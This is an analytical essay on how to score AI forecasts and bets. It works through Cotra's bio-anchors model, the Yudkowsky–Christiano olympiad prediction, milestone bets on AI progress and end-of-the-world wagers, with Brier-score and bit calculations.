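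Graders can limit their own freedom by stating in advance what would change each verdict. The tracker does this for each prediction, and so does *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, the grader called three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge.

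### The wrong input in Cotra's model

A forecast that comes from a model can be checked through the model's inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that put AGI in about the 2050s. She used "biological anchors", such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. She then estimated how fast the industry's effective computation was growing, meaning the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. The model's date for AGI is when effective computation reaches the amount needed for training.

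In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with newer figures from Epoch AI. He built on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold each year, but Epoch's figure was 10.7-fold. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation available at the start, the higher rate shortens the wait from about 22 years to 12. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's version gives a forecast of 2030 instead of 2043.

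Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Her main source was a study that found that the computation needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but she assumed a lower rate because she thought progress on such a narrow task might be unusually fast. Alexander says later research found the opposite, with faster progress on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

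Checking inputs leaves less room for generosity than grading a story, and it shows where the forecast went wrong. But it does not show that the model works. Epoch's figures include projections of what companies plan to do, and Alexander likes the corrected date of 2030 because it "matches the current vibes". He was comparing one forecast with other forecasts, including those of a team he had worked with. He also thinks several of Cotra's guesses about the length of task an AGI must be able to handle were wrong by at least a factor of ten, but that the high and low ones cancelled out. He couldn't tell whether this was good design or luck.

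A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's answer, and that if she had used a higher number for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had found only one suitable study, so she had little choice. The reader pointed out that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher number for algorithms. This shows that a reasonable person could have got an earlier date from the model in other ways, though not that she bent it to fit.

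The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the date Alexander now considers the median. He cites Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for some of the most important inputs. Yudkowsky had criticised the model because he expected some new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that AGI would come sooner than the 2050s, but he thinks no such approach has appeared so far.

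### Ten tasks at 80% and 20%

Cotra's later forecasts are much easier to score. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She scored them early, as of 13 August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
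|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
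| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Because she gave probabilities, a reader can tell what would count as a good result. By December, AI should have done about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the harder ones. The August results can't show this yet, because AI may still do more of the tasks by December.

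Cotra graded herself with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a birthday party without anyone publicising it, while Sol and Cotra rated this less likely. The maths paper was also unclear. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people told Cotra that it still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. The Millennium-class solution in September made the mathematical part of her question much clearer, but not the part about writing.

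With only ten predictions, one such ruling can change the score a lot. Suppose that by December AI has done four of the easier tasks and, leaving aside the paper, none of the harder ones. Cotra's Brier score is 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16 if it does, even though one success in five is exactly what 20% implies.

The wording of one task also changed. In January the AI had to match "a top player" of *Slay the Spire 2*, but the August version specified a top player with 50 hours of practice. The change didn't affect the verdict, because AI was well short of both standards. In a closer case, a grader would have to use the January wording.

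Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This figure is an impression, because she had given probabilities for the end of the year rather than dates for each task. For 2025, she had instead overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in a forecasting survey, though she had badly underestimated revenue. Two years of errors in opposite directions are not enough to show that her forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

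### From the early steps to the ending

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his 2021 essay should raise her trust in *AI 2027*. He said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The essay followed AI from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing and acting as an agent. *AI 2027* predicts many more changes of this size in less time, including new kinds of AI system and an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who understands language models well can get every step up to 2026 right and still be wrong about what happens when AI does the research.

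The success of a forecast's early steps is evidence for its ending only if people who expected a different ending thought those steps were less likely. Suppose one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2027 and another expects AI to level off as a useful tool, but both gave better coding agents an 80% chance of arriving in 2025. When the agents arrive, the first forecaster gains log₂(0.8/0.8) = 0 bits of evidence over the second. Many of the successful predictions in *AI 2027* are of this kind, because few people who followed the field in April 2025 would have bet against them.

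Cotra also noted that she had picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She therefore did not automatically raise her forecasts for more extreme events, such as the 10% chance she had given in January to near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026.

Uplift is a better test because the ending of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. In February it was the scenario's worst numerical result, but by November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if this is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's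 whole research staff would arrive before 2029.

The new grade is much less certain than a benchmark score, since METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also uses a different measure from the February grade, which concerned only research on software. It doesn't settle Kokotajlo's dispute with Erdil about research with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock is still growing.

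## What did the Yudkowsky–Christiano maths olympiad prediction show?

Forecasters who disagree can look together for an early development on which their predictions differ. Yudkowsky and Christiano tried this in late 2021. After many hours of discussion, with help from several colleagues, they found one near-term question on which both would give a probability. The question was whether an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano settled on 8% and Yudkowsky on 16%. In July 2025, two AI systems reached the gold-medal score.

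### The search for a disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about how AI would come to transform the world. Christiano expected AI to grow steadily more useful in every field, so that any world-changing system would have slightly worse predecessors that were already very valuable. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could be an odd prototype from an obscure part of the field, with no profitable predecessor that was nearly as capable. But each believed that his view fitted the present well, and when they asked each other for a bold prediction about the next few years, both were disappointed.

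Cotra, who was also in the conversation, suggested that they take a basket of performance measures, see how scores had risen with model size, and bet on how many would jump above the trend within two or three years. In the transcript that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published in December 2021, Yudkowsky agreed in principle but expected the idea to fail, because he and Christiano would both look up the past data and make similar forecasts from it. He also thought that benchmark trends were especially likely to continue, because researchers work to raise those scores. He cared more about sudden changes in what a system could actually do, which are much harder to define in advance.

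They made more progress when they discussed past advances. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Christiano estimated from the original paper that it had been worth about 100 times more computing power in translating English to German, and about ten times more in English to French. He counted this against his own view, but predicted that such leaps would shrink as fields became more crowded. He said it would also count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, then Google's other AI lab, by a factor of ten on translation within a year. This was close to a bet, but neither man gave a probability, and Yudkowsky doubted that any company would publish the figures needed to settle it.

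### Who was unwilling to bet?

Christiano thought the problem was that Yudkowsky would not state forecasts. He made a standing offer to bet, largely because he was frustrated at hearing that reality keeps surprising people like him. He argued that if his way of reasoning was as bad as Yudkowsky said, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future case where it would go wrong. If Yudkowsky couldn't, then the two agreed about everything observable before AGI, and Yudkowsky should not claim that events supported him. The alignment researcher Alex Turner later said much the same, and thought the olympiad question was a feeble result for so much effort.

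Bensinger called Turner's summary unfair. He said Yudkowsky claims to know roughly where AI is going but not how it will get there. People could work out from physics that a probe would one day reach the Moon, but not in which year, or what rockets would be able to do five years later. Someone in that position has no rival forecast for next year, but he can bet that a confident opponent will be wrong more often than the opponent expects. Yudkowsky had repeatedly offered to do this if Christiano would write out a list of predictions.

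Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant. Christiano thought it might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano replied that a commercial flop would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. He said only a big jump in value would count against his view, so they would have to bet on whether revenue would exceed some figure.

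Turner objected that a list of Christiano's predictions would leave all the risk with Christiano, while Yudkowsky judged the outcome against an unwritten standard of his own. Turner said he would prefer a formal proposal with resolution criteria and a score for each man.

Yudkowsky could have met that objection with a single number. Suppose Christiano makes 20 predictions and gives each of them 90%. Yudkowsky has no opinion on any particular one, but thinks that only about three quarters of such confident predictions come true, and so gives 75% to them all. If n come true, Christiano's lead in bits is

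n × log₂(0.90/0.75) − (20 − n) × log₂(0.25/0.10)

Christiano leads by 2.1 bits with 18 successes and trails by 2.7 with 15. He needs at least 17 to lead. Bensinger is therefore right that someone can bet on the future being unpredictable, and Turner is right that both sides must give numbers for the bet. Yudkowsky would also have to see the list before choosing his number, because Christiano could otherwise fill it with safe predictions.

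Christiano had sketched a smaller version using eight unlikely events, each given 4% by him and 12% by Yudkowsky, but they never found eight such events. The odds would have doubled in Christiano's favour if none of the events happened, and moved towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6 if exactly one did.

### Bets that pay out at the end of the world

Yudkowsky named some signs that would suggest Christiano's view was right, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling in four years before AI destroyed it. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected a $10 trillion model only after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He thought they could bet on something milder, such as training runs costing $1 billion, which he assumed Yudkowsky considered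 much less likely than he did.

That left economic growth as a possible subject for a bet. Christiano gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, because of automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky could win early only if the world came so close to ending that there was no time left for four such years. Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out just before the end, under somewhat arbitrary conditions. In an earlier conversation, Yudkowsky had conceded that there would be "some tiny utility" in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end.

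The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was a better candidate. Yudkowsky thought a machine might well prove it while AI was still doing little for the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky wouldn't go that high, because he wasn't sure that anyone would get round to the problem before the world ended, and he worried that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. He wanted another forecaster's estimate of that second risk before betting at even 80%. Christiano added that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, and they moved on to other ideas.

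An AI produced a proof in November 2026, when the world economy was growing at far less than 7% a year. Yudkowsky never gave a probability, so nobody can score his prediction. If he had said 80%, he would have gained log₂(0.80/0.33) = 1.3 bits, more than he gained from the olympiad.

### From 1% to 8%

The olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, who get three problems on each of two days. They have four and a half hours each day, and each problem is worth seven points. Christiano competed in 2008.

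In the comments under one of their published conversations, Yudkowsky said he suspected he was more optimistic than Christiano about software that proves theorems, and asked what it would be unable to do in the next five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins an olympiad gold medal, and said it was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to see shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano gave a gold medal in 2024 a probability of about 1%, which he later changed to 2%, and gave less than 4% for one by the end of 2025.

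A reader pointed out that Metaculus put the chance of the challenge being met by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He had roughly doubled the Metaculus figure on the spot, and said he would have to look into the subject before going higher.

The 8% and the 16% were for slightly different events. The challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, and Yudkowsky dropped that condition as soon as he noticed it. One reader suggested that the Metaculus forecasters were closer to Yudkowsky than they looked, because they had to allow for a company winning gold and keeping its system private. So it is unclear how far ahead of them Yudkowsky was.

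Christiano went through the olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very good theorem prover sitting each one. A gold medal seemed unlikely in four years and tough but possible in another four, and in the remaining two he could picture a machine managing it. He had remembered that a gold usually took five correct solutions, but found that four were often enough. An AI could also try every year until it got an easy paper. He wrote that he was "feeling bad about my 4%" and raised his estimate to 8%.

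Christiano kept 4% for a different event, that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. This forecast was closer to his view that machines would struggle with the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that event.

In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a system that had solved a couple of olympiad problems, Christiano set out both forecasts in *imo challenge bet with eliezer* and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky thought a gold medal would deserve more than one bit of credit, he should state a higher probability in advance, so that Christiano would get more credit if there was no medal. At 30%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits with a gold medal and lost 0.4 without one. Yudkowsky didn't revise his forecast, and Christiano treated it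 as exactly 16%.

### One bit against an eighth

The table shows what each outcome was worth. The last row is for an onlooker who began by trusting the two men equally.

| | Gold medal | No gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.10 to 1 for Christiano |
| Bits | 1 | 0.13, about an eighth |
| Onlooker's trust in Yudkowsky | 67% | 48% |

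Nobody could expect to learn much from such a question. Even if 8% had been exactly right, Christiano's average gain would have been

0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits

If 16% had been exactly right, Yudkowsky's average gain would have been 0.05 bits. Christiano was uneasy about his position and would have preferred to be near 50% while Yudkowsky held the more extreme view. They had looked for outcomes Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

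Christiano also announced how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to 40%. He might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are big steps, but he thought he would probably never have to take them. If a medal has an 8% chance and would move him to 40%, then consistency requires only a small step down without one:

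(25% − 0.08 × 40%) / 0.92 = 23.7%

In the same post he explained why the question was a poor test of their main dispute. It mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field with little funding that he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. A gold medal would therefore be weak evidence about his central claim, that progress is smooth in crowded fields where a lot of money is at stake.

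Christiano first wrote that someone who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal, an update of one bit. One reader thought even this was too much, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The reader would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, or Christiano's by 1.005 if there was none. Christiano largely agreed and moved his sentence to a footnote. A one-bit update would be right if the two probabilities followed from two theories of AI, but they came from a few hours' thought at most and were only loosely connected to either man's theory.

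### Five problems out of six

DeepMind came close a year early, in July 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, according to a comment under *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, so one more point would not have settled the forecast.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set the terms on which he would concede and posted them on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market that a reader had set up about the forecast. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to four and a half hours a day. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. They could grade the answers themselves, as long as their verdict was defensible.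 If they made the attempt within a week, he would give them the benefit of the doubt about whether they had adjusted the system.

Students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quoted OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. The model had worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or the internet, and had solved five problems for 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for its system, whose answers the olympiad's graders had marked. Both systems failed on problem 6.

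The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that extra time, or choosing among many attempts, could turn a bronze medallist into a gold one. Christiano's terms had already covered both points. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes.

### Was problem 6 the hardest?

In 2022 Christiano wrote a rule for picking the hardest problem. The rule picked problem 6 unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those two cases it picked problem 3. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists problem 6 at the 2025 olympiad as combinatorics, so it was the hardest under his rule. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind solved it.

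The 2024 result is less obvious, because DeepMind solved problem 6 that year. But problem 6 was algebra (a functional equation) and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 was the one that counted under the rule. DeepMind's systems failed to solve it, and the event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance never happened.

Christiano's 4% forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.0016, but it doesn't show that he forecast better than Yudkowsky, who never answered the question. He did better than at least one reader, who had thought an AI more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold and had offered to bet on it. The reader reasoned, sensibly, that olympiad organisers choose problems that are hard for people, and that software can sometimes solve those by brute force. A program with the right tool can prove Problem 3 from 2005, for instance, in one line. Christiano had replied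 that the reader might well be right, and that such cases alone could push the chance above 4%.

The forecast was also right by only a year. Christiano predicted that the hardest problems would take AI longer than a gold medal, and they did, but by August 2026 Cotra had marked the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad as solved.

Luck affected both of his forecasts. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of every olympiad problem. He rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. He rated problem 6 at 50, a rating only two other problems had received in that time. A typical exam would have made gold harder to win and the hardest problem easier to solve.

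### How much credit does Yudkowsky deserve?

Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, but it happened. Their Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, both far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Some readers of the 2022 post did much better. One gave 30%. Another bet the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40% and thought 40% was still too high. Copying the 40% price would have put a forecaster 1.3 bits ahead of Yudkowsky, a bigger lead than Yudkowsky's over Christiano. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%.

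How they chose the question also matters. In his 2025 notes on Manifold, Christiano blamed part of his error on adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to each of ten events, and the true chance is 3% for nine of them and 13% for the tenth. The forecaster is right on average, but an opponent looking for the worst number will choose the tenth, and a bet on that event alone will make the forecaster look badly calibrated. Christiano would have chosen questions about economic growth in return, but those could not resolve for decades.

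Yudkowsky still deserves some credit, because finding the weakest forecast on someone's list takes judgement. He did it here without studying the subject, though.

Christiano named a second bias, a tendency to overestimate how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He had competed in the olympiad, and his first reaction was that a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week after reading old papers, without seeing any new AI progress, and took this to mean that the early error had little to do with forecasting AI. He suspected that a wish to stay consistent with his first answer had kept the final figure too low. But he thought these biases mattered less than the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, which over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

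Yudkowsky and Christiano also worded their predictions differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems at any time that year, and far more if they could use any past paper. He asked Yudkowsky how he would judge the outcome. If the first gold-level result had come in November, Yudkowsky could have claimed victory while Christiano held that they had predicted different events. The result came in July and satisfied both versions.

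Christiano has since confirmed that he lost, and his larger forecasts have moved well past the update he promised. He had said he would move to 40% by 2040 if there was a gold medal, but by 2026 he was giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Yudkowsky had not clarified his side of the forecast when Christiano wrote the 2025 notes, and he has not commented since in the discussion under *imo challenge bet with eliezer*.

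### Was the gold medal a surprise?

Epoch AI argued that the gold medal taught observers little about what AI could do. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved. In May 2025, for example, Google had announced that a version of Gemini had solved an American olympiad problem that Chen rated at 30. The sixth problem was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The advance was in reliability, because each new system had to submit a single answer per problem and produced five complete proofs.

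Yudkowsky's one bit of evidence still counts despite this. Epoch AI was asking what someone who had followed the field until July 2025 should learn from the contest, whereas the forecasts dated from early 2022. Most of the surprising progress came before the exam, in steps that included DeepMind's silver-medal result. A score for a 2022 forecast includes all of that progress.

Epoch AI's account bears on the larger update Christiano had promised, from 30% to 50% on an abrupt takeoff. He had reasoned that a gold medal would show the importance of engineering effort over slow, smooth scaling. A silver followed by a gold a year later, with AI still failing on the same kinds of problem, looks fairly smooth. Two rival companies also reached the same score in the same week, which fits Christiano's picture of a crowded field in which nobody gets far ahead. But OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a small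 team got the result with an idea few people believed in, and that it surprised many of the company's own researchers. That is much closer to how Yudkowsky expects breakthroughs to happen.

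## What have other bets on AI progress settled?

An olympiad gold medal was also one of seven milestones in a bet for real money. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of ability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to stake up to $1,000 against it. They bet that no more than one of these things would happen in time:

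- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.
- A company trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the maths olympiad.
- A robot washes and puts away dishes reliably at nearly human speed.
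- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, the other side had to stake three dollars to win one. Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500.

Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure of two milestones by 2030 to expect a profit. Barnett, on the other side, could expect one even if he thought he would probably lose, and he did think so. If his chance of losing was 60%, his average gain was

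0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but GPT-4 had just come out, readers were already declaring victory, and he did not want to face years of such claims. Because both men conceded so early, nobody had to rule on the detailed terms.

### Two out of seven

Barnett reviewed his list and found a problem with every item except the dishwashing robot, which he still thought was a sound choice. He had thought random guessing would score 20% on MMLU, but it scores 25%, and he decided that even 80% would not show much competence. The computing power used for training had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would easily have passed his threshold in another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. The 100,000-mile bar for driving was lower than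 he had imagined, because a human driver covers well over that distance in a lifetime.

The MATH benchmark embarrassed him most. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as very hard and on the best model's score of only 6.9%. When a Google model passed 50% in June 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model that nobody had bothered to replace. He concluded that the test was easy and moved his AGI forecast by only a few years. A reader objected that he should still have learned something from the result, since existing models had evidently been better at mathematics than he had thought.

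The list had another weakness, which Barnett didn't mention. Suppose each milestone had a 25% chance of happening by the deadline, independently of the others. The chance of at least two is

1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ = 56%

Someone could therefore doubt every item on the list and still be wrong to bet against two of them. (Progress in AI tends to lift several scores together, which would bring the figure down somewhat.)

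### What the loss did not settle

One reader told Barnett that he should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, because the bet had been meant to test that claim and he had lost. Barnett disagreed. He said his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. He expected regulation, war and other delays to keep impressive software from changing the world quickly.

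He was right that the reader's conclusion didn't follow, because many people with long timelines had also expected a quick run of milestones. To use invented numbers, if the run had a 95% chance under short timelines and a 50% chance under long ones, someone who began with 30% confidence in short timelines should have 45% after seeing it. But Barnett and Besiroglu had invited the reader's mistake by presenting the bet as a reply to a post about danger. Several people pointed out at the time that someone could agree with the whole post and still decline the bet, or take the bet without believing the post.

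Barnett also took the optimistic side of a bet with the same fault. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on a labour economics exam set by Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect betting record. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria, and bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest exams by 30 January 2029. Within months GPT-4 was doing far better, and Caplan reported with some awe, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, that it got an A and the top score on an exam for a brand-new course. A reader had already asked whether exam marks mean anything, since what AI does in school overlaps so little with what people do at work. So Caplan could lose the bet and still be right that AI will take decades to change the economy.

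Both bets used an easily measured proxy for the disputed claim. AI can satisfy the proxy while the claim remains unresolved, but bettors who want a result within a few years have few alternatives.

Bets on economic statistics come closer to the real disagreement. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they measure from the peak so that a rebound from a recession won't count, and they count only humans as people, even if official statistics are compiled differently by then. Growth that fast would be hard to explain away, but its absence would be weaker evidence, because AI could become extremely capable several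 years before output rose so quickly.

Adding more statistics to a bet doesn't necessarily help. The writer Freddie deBoer offered in 2026 to bet that the American economy would still look fairly normal on 14 February 2029. *zeshen's Shortform* lists his conditions, which include unemployment of no more than 18%, GDP between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026, and no occupational category losing half its jobs. He loses if any one of them fails, whereas any two successes were enough to beat Barnett and Besiroglu. Kling noted in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer could lose because some tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

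Statistics also change for reasons unrelated to AI. David Manheim, a superforecaster, will win $2,000 if American unemployment reaches 8% in 2027. His reasons for betting included both short AI timelines and pessimism about the government's economic policy.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect after winning, so the optimist usually pays at the start and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives. In the best-known example, described in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed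 and was trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

Caplan regarded this as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because $100 invested at 5.5% above inflation also doubles in 13 years. A borrower who could earn more than that elsewhere would have taken Yudkowsky's side without any fear of AI, so these terms don't necessarily imply a 50% chance of doom, even though they seem to at first.

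A larger bet shows how much this matters. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, on behalf of Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it came. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, worked out what he needed to break even. Shares had historically returned 5% a year above inflation, so over 3.67 years each euro would otherwise have grown to

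1.05^3.67 = €1.20

The bet pays two euros for one, so Grilo needed at least a 1.20/2 = 60% chance of getting the money. He would get it only if humanity survived and Colbourn was willing and able to pay. The table separates these two conditions and gives the highest probability of extinction at which someone in Grilo's position would still break even.

| Return available elsewhere | Payment certain | 90% chance of payment | 75% chance of payment |
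|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| 5% a year | 40% | 34% | 20% |
| 10% a year | 29% | 21% | 5% |

The same stake can therefore imply a probability from 5% to 50%, depending on assumptions unrelated to AI. The terms of the bet did not reveal Grilo's own estimate of the risk, which was one in ten million a year.

Colbourn's beliefs are just as hard to infer from them. He put the chance that he would never have to pay at about 50%, which made the bet roughly fair to him. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028, and wanted to show publicly how serious he was. A critic told him he could instead borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that a loan would not have attracted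 as much attention.

Securing the repayment is harder still. Colbourn looked into using his house as collateral, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that if Colbourn locked up €20,000 to guarantee payment, he would have less money to use before the end of the world than if he had never made the bet. The pessimist gains from the advance only if he is free to spend it, but that freedom makes the optimist doubt that he will be repaid. Grilo relied instead on what he knew of Colbourn's character.

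Colbourn has since accepted $250 from Caplan in return for $500 in 2030. Caplan (2026) points out in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he will double his money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year, compared with the 5.5% Yudkowsky had offered. Caplan added that he had never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and suggested that pessimists didn't take their own view seriously. That conclusion is hasty, because someone who gives doom a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the debts, and few lenders offer large unsecured loans anyway.

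Money may be the wrong thing to bet if AI could make it worthless to the winner. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), Kokotajlo suggested paying people with longer timelines now in return for a promise to admit publicly that he had been right if they later came to agree with him. He also considered paying them for a two-hour conversation about their reasons. Either would give him something he could use before money became worthless to him.

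### Who decides?

For bets on AGI itself, someone has to judge whether it has arrived. Kokotajlo accepted $1,000 from another forecaster and will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Ramana Kumar will decide, using a list of guidelines that includes solving hard maths problems unlike any in the training data and withstanding hostile questioning. The list is explicitly described as a moving goalpost, and only Kumar may change it. This lets him account for unexpected developments, but it also makes the result depend on his idea of AGI. We can infer almost nothing about Kokotajlo's forecast from the odds, because even before interest he can expect to profit if he gives AGI more than a 9% chance.

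In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky owes him $1,000. Caplan judges the bet himself, but Karnofsky needs only for the condition to be "plausible", and Caplan has promised to count odd kinds of production that official figures miss, such as AIs building things in space for their own purposes.

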